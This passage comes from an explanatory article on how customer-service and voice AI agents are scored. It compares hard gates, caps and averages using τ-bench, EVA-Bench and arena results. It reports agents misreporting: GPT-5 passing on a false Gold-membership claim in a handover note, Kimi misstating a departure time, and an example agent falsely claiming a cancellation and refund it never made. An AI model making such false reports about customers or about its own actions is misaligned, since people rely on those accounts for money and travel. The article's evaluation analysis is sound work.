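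| Airline: successes that broke a condition | 27% | 38% | 78% |
| Airline: pass^4 | 44% → 18% | 28% → 6% | 18% → 2% |

Some of the breaches behind these figures would have done real damage. In one airline conversation, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. GPT-5 looked up the profile, which listed a regular membership, but transferred the customer with a note describing her as a Gold member. The database was unchanged, as it should have been, so τ-bench gave full marks. Whoever received the note might well have paid compensation that the airline didn't owe. In another conversation, Kimi booked the right flight but told the customer that it left at 5 PM instead of 11 PM.

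In retail, Mistral ranked above Kimi before the gate was applied and below Kimi afterwards. A plain average of the success rate and the six conditions also puts Kimi ahead, by 0.84 to 0.74, so the reversal comes from counting the conditions at all rather than from using a gate. Using the gate instead of the average affects the level of the scores much more than the ranking. Kimi averages 0.84, but only 27% of its conversations were both successful and free of breaches.

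### Objections to the gate

The gate gives zero for any breach, whether the agent misstates a departure time by six hours or leaves a minor question unanswered. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting breaches by the risk they pose to the operator.

The problem gets worse as the number of rules grows. *Willful Disobedience* automatically extracted dozens of rules from the τ²-bench policies and used LLM judges to check each conversation against them. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet conversations that received full marks on the benchmark, 48 contained at least one procedural breach. The most frequent breach was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. Another was telling a customer that their itinerary "now makes more sense", when the policy forbids subjective comments. If any breach had counted as a failure, only ten of the 58 conversations would have passed, and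 an operator could not have told from that total whether the breaches were dangerous or trivial.

A gate also multiplies the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly fails a sound conversation on each of m conditions with probability f, and these errors are independent, an agent that never breaks a condition will pass only

(1 − f)^m

of its conversations. With six conditions and a 3% false-alarm rate on each, a faultless agent would score 83%, and its pass^4 would be just 48%.

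Judge errors explain little of the fall that Cao and colleagues found, at least for GPT-5. The researchers read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed about 94–95% as real breaches. For GPT-5, the judge flagged 32 of about 120 successes, and two of those flags were wrong. If the other 88 successes were sound, the six conditions together wrongly rejected about 2% of sound conversations, a far smaller share than in the example above. Correcting the two errors would raise GPT-5's gated success rate only from 44% to 45%.

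However, nobody reviewed the successes that the judge passed, so the true share of breaches could be higher. This matters most for GPT-5, because it judged its own conversations and may have been lenient. The full review covered only the airline tasks, and Kimi and Mistral swapped positions in the retail tasks.

The benchmark itself caused some breaches. In one case, a simulated customer with a family emergency asked to cancel a ticket that the policy did not allow her to cancel. GPT-5 correctly refused, offered her a new flight for $186, and asked her to confirm. She agreed but ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could book the flight. The judge recorded a promise without a matching tool call. If the agent had booked the flight, τ-bench would have failed it for changing the database.

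All three models date from the second half of 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how current agents perform, but the method still applies.

### Caps and other softer gates

Several evaluators have sought a compromise between an average and a hard gate. *AgentAudit* (2026) describes a weighted total of ten scores, out of 100. If security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity scores 29.9 or less, the total can't exceed 30. The cap prevents high scores elsewhere from offsetting a severe failure, but it also hides differences, and several of the published totals are exactly 30.

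The scoring program in *Willful Disobedience* uses a cap that moves with the failure:

total = the lower of (lowest critical score, weighted average of all scores)

An agent's overall score can be no higher than its score on its worst critical measure, so an agent that scores 10 on that measure can get at most 10 overall. The designers warn that one mistake can count twice when two rules overlap. This double counting unfairly lowers an average, but it doesn't change a product of zeros and ones, because one zero already makes the product zero.

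*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, uses a pattern called "gate-and-score". In a manufacturing task, the agent writes instructions for a cutting machine. If the simulated cutter collides with something, the score is zero. Otherwise, the score depends on how closely the finished part matches the design. The same pattern suits customer service. A false claim about a refund could set the score to zero, and replies without one could be scored on completeness and tone.

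### Two scores for voice agents: EVA-Bench

*EVA-Bench* combines gates with separate reporting. Its developers at the software company ServiceNow tested 12 voice systems on 213 scenarios in airline service, personnel services and IT support, with five attempts at each. A call passes on accuracy only if

task completion = 1, faithfulness ≥ 0.5 and speech fidelity ≥ 0.95

and on experience only if

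turn-taking ≥ 0.8, conversation progression ≥ 0.5 and conciseness ≥ 0.5.

Speech fidelity measures whether the agent pronounces details such as confirmation codes and amounts correctly. Turn-taking measures whether it avoids both interruptions and long silences. The developers score accuracy and conversation quality separately, and within each score, a strong result on one measure can't make up for a weak result on another. Because the two scores aren't merged, an operator has to decide how much accuracy is worth giving up for a better conversation.

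No system passed more than half its calls on both. These four show the range:

| System | Task completion | Mean faithfulness | Accuracy passes | Experience passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova-3 + GPT-5.4 + Sonic 3 | 60.9% | 0.75 | 50.4% | 0.7% |
| Scribe + Gemini 3 Flash + Conversational v3 | 73.6% | 0.46 | 49.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 73.9% | 0.36 | 46.7% | 57% |
| Whisper + Qwen3.5-27B + Voxtral | 41.7% | 0.55 | 20.5% | 27.3% |

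GPT-Realtime-1.5 handles speech directly, while each of the others links a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser.

Within the accuracy score, low faithfulness can offset a lead in task completion. GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 13 points higher than the GPT-5.4 system on task completion but much lower on faithfulness, and the two ended up about level on accuracy.

The GPT-5.4 system was accurate but slow, while the Qwen system was quicker but wrong far more often, so they need different fixes. Averaging accuracy and experience would hide this difference, because the GPT-5.4 system would score 25.6% and the Qwen system 23.9%.

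The hard thresholds also obscure differences between measures. The GPT-5.4 system had good mean scores for conciseness (0.84) and progression (0.74), but its experience score was only 0.7%, almost entirely because it scored 0.28 on turn-taking. That score was low because the system took more than five seconds on average to respond when it had to call a tool. The developers used default settings and none of the usual methods for reducing delays, so an operator might be able to fix much of this without changing the model. An evaluator who publishes a gated score should therefore publish its components too.

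The judges in *EVA-Bench* agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another (kappa 0.78–0.85). Software also checked each simulated caller and repeated the call if the caller had departed from its instructions. This happened in 12% of trials in a check of four systems. These precautions make it less likely that a system failed because of a fault in the test, although the callers were still simulated.

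### When callers prefer the less successful agent

Ranking agents by real callers' preferences also gives different results from ranking them by task success. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview*, paid participants phone two anonymous systems with the same request, such as booking a dental appointment, and choose the call they prefer. A separate check of the log shows whether each system made the right final tool calls.

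Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* reports both caller preference and task completion. In one version, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had the highest preference rating, 1046, but completed only 74.6% of tasks. OpenAI's GPT Realtime from August 2025 had a rating of 944 and completed 89.4%. By the Elo formula, callers would prefer the Gemini system in about 64% of pairs, even though it failed more than twice as often. The comparison is imperfect because more than half the scenarios involve no tools and count only towards preference. Newer systems had raised task completion to 94.7% by August 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

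Combining response and action scores into a single index requires deciding in advance how many failed bookings a pleasant conversation can offset. Reporting the scores separately lets a restaurant that can easily correct a wrong booking weigh them differently from a bank.

In its guide to evaluating voice agents, OpenAI says that completing the task correctly and conversing well can't make up for each other. Yet to pass, an agent only has to achieve the intended outcome, leave the right records and obey the mandatory constraints. Delays, interruptions and silences are reported separately, so an agent that makes the right booking after long silences can still pass. Evaluators also need to check those separate figures to catch a poor conversation.

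### The cancelled flight under all three methods

The bereaved customer's conversation now has a full set of scores. We can compare it with a hypothetical one in which a curt agent offers no condolences but explains the refund rules correctly and transfers the conversation to a colleague.

| Measure | What the original agent did | Original agent | Curt agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| End state (bookings table only) | Rightly left the booking unchanged | 1 | 1 |
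| Policy compliance | Issued no forbidden refund | 1 | 1 |
| Factual accuracy | Got one of three claims right | 0.33 | 1 |
| Claims about actions | Falsely reported a cancellation and a refund | 0 | 1 |
| Relevance | Addressed the request | 1 | 1 |
| User effort | Asked no needless questions | 1 | 1 |
| Tone | Met all three criteria on the form | 1 | 0 |
| Escalation | Missed a necessary handover | 0 | 1 |
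| Equal-weight average | | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Gated score | | 0 | 1 |

The curt agent has the higher average, but a conversation that left the customer with an active booking and no refund still receives two thirds of the available marks. Which agent scores higher also depends on the weights. If tone counted for 30% and each of the other seven measures for 10%, the original agent would lead by 0.73 to 0.70.

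For the gated score, the two agents have to pass on the end state, policy compliance, factual accuracy, claims about actions and escalation. The original agent fails three of these five. It also gets zero under the formula that Cao and colleagues use, even though it passes the check of the bookings table:

U′ = 1 × 1 × 0 × 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 = 0

The zeros are for policy faithfulness and for claims about actions. A cap like the one in *AgentAudit*, applied to the claims about actions, would reduce the original agent's average from 67 to 30 out of 100.

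The gate correctly rejects the reply, but the operator needs the separate scores to see what to fix. Those scores suggest making the agent quote the refund rules from the policy, stopping it from reporting actions without a successful tool call, and having ordinary code enforce the handover. They also show that the curt agent's manner needs work, even though its gated score is perfect.

### What to gate, what to average and what to track

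A dimension belongs in the gate if no other strength could make up for failing on it. For example, a warm tone can't make up for a false report of a cancellation, and only makes the report more convincing. By contrast, a customer may reasonably forgive one unnecessary question if the agent then solves the problem.

The check also has to be accurate enough that it rarely fails a sound conversation. By the formula for judge errors, for a faultless agent to pass at least 95% of conversations with six conditions to meet, each check can wrongly fail at most about 0.9% of sound conversations. To keep the agent's pass^4 at 95%, the limit is about 0.2%. Software can be that accurate for many checks of records and tool calls. An LLM judge often can't, so a person should confirm its flags before they set a score to zero. Cao and colleagues' review of 131 conversations suggests that people can do this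 for a test, though not for all of an operator's live traffic.

Averages suit qualities that customers would trade against one another, provided that agents actually differ on them.

Applied to customer service, these principles lead to the following division:

| Dimension | Use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| End state, including requests waiting for staff | Gate | It decides whether the customer gets the right outcome, and software can check it |
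| Claims about actions | Gate | A false claim stops the customer from seeking help |
| Amounts, dates and rules that the customer will rely on | Gate | An error can cost the customer money or a flight |
| Forbidden or unconfirmed write calls | Gate | They may be impossible to reverse |
| Handovers that the policy explicitly requires | Gate | The agent isn't allowed to finish alone |
| Completeness, user effort and tone | Average | Customers can accept a little less of one for more of another |
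| Minor breaches of procedure | Track | A gate would bury serious failures among trivial ones |
| Needless handovers | Track | They cost staff time but still lead to help |
| Hallucination in earlier steps | Track | It explains failures, and any harm should show up in a gated measure |
| Cost | Track | Its importance depends on the operator's budget |
| User ratings and repeat contact | Track | They arrive late and cover only some conversations |

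An omission that only makes a reply less complete counts in the average score, but one that makes the reply misleading falls under the pass/fail gate. For example, a reply that leaves out a loyalty offer is less complete, while one that promises a refund without saying that a human must approve it is misleading. Unless the operator lists the facts that matter for each type of request, graders will disagree about which omissions are misleading.

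The operator should calculate pass^k on the gated score, because a customer needs the right records and a true account of them in the same conversation. Separate averages for records and reports aren't enough to calculate how often an agent gets both right. If it gets the records right in 90% of conversations and its reports right in 90%, it could get both right in anywhere from 80% to 90%, depending on how often the failures coincide.

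If averages include only conversations that pass the gate, an agent that passes only easy tasks will seem quicker and kinder than one that also passes hard tasks, where customers are upset and the solution takes more steps. In a test, the operator can avoid this by comparing completeness, effort and tone only on tasks that both agents passed.

No agent will pass every gate in every conversation, so an operator must also set a maximum rate for each type of gated failure before releasing an agent. The limits can be stricter for more harmful failures, which partly answers the objection that a gate treats all breaches alike. An airline might tolerate a wrong date for a refund's arrival in one of every 200 conversations, but a false report of a cancellation in only one of every 1,000. Showing that an agent meets a strict limit takes a large test. Even if the airline finds no false reports of a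 cancellation, it needs about 3,000 conversations to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000.
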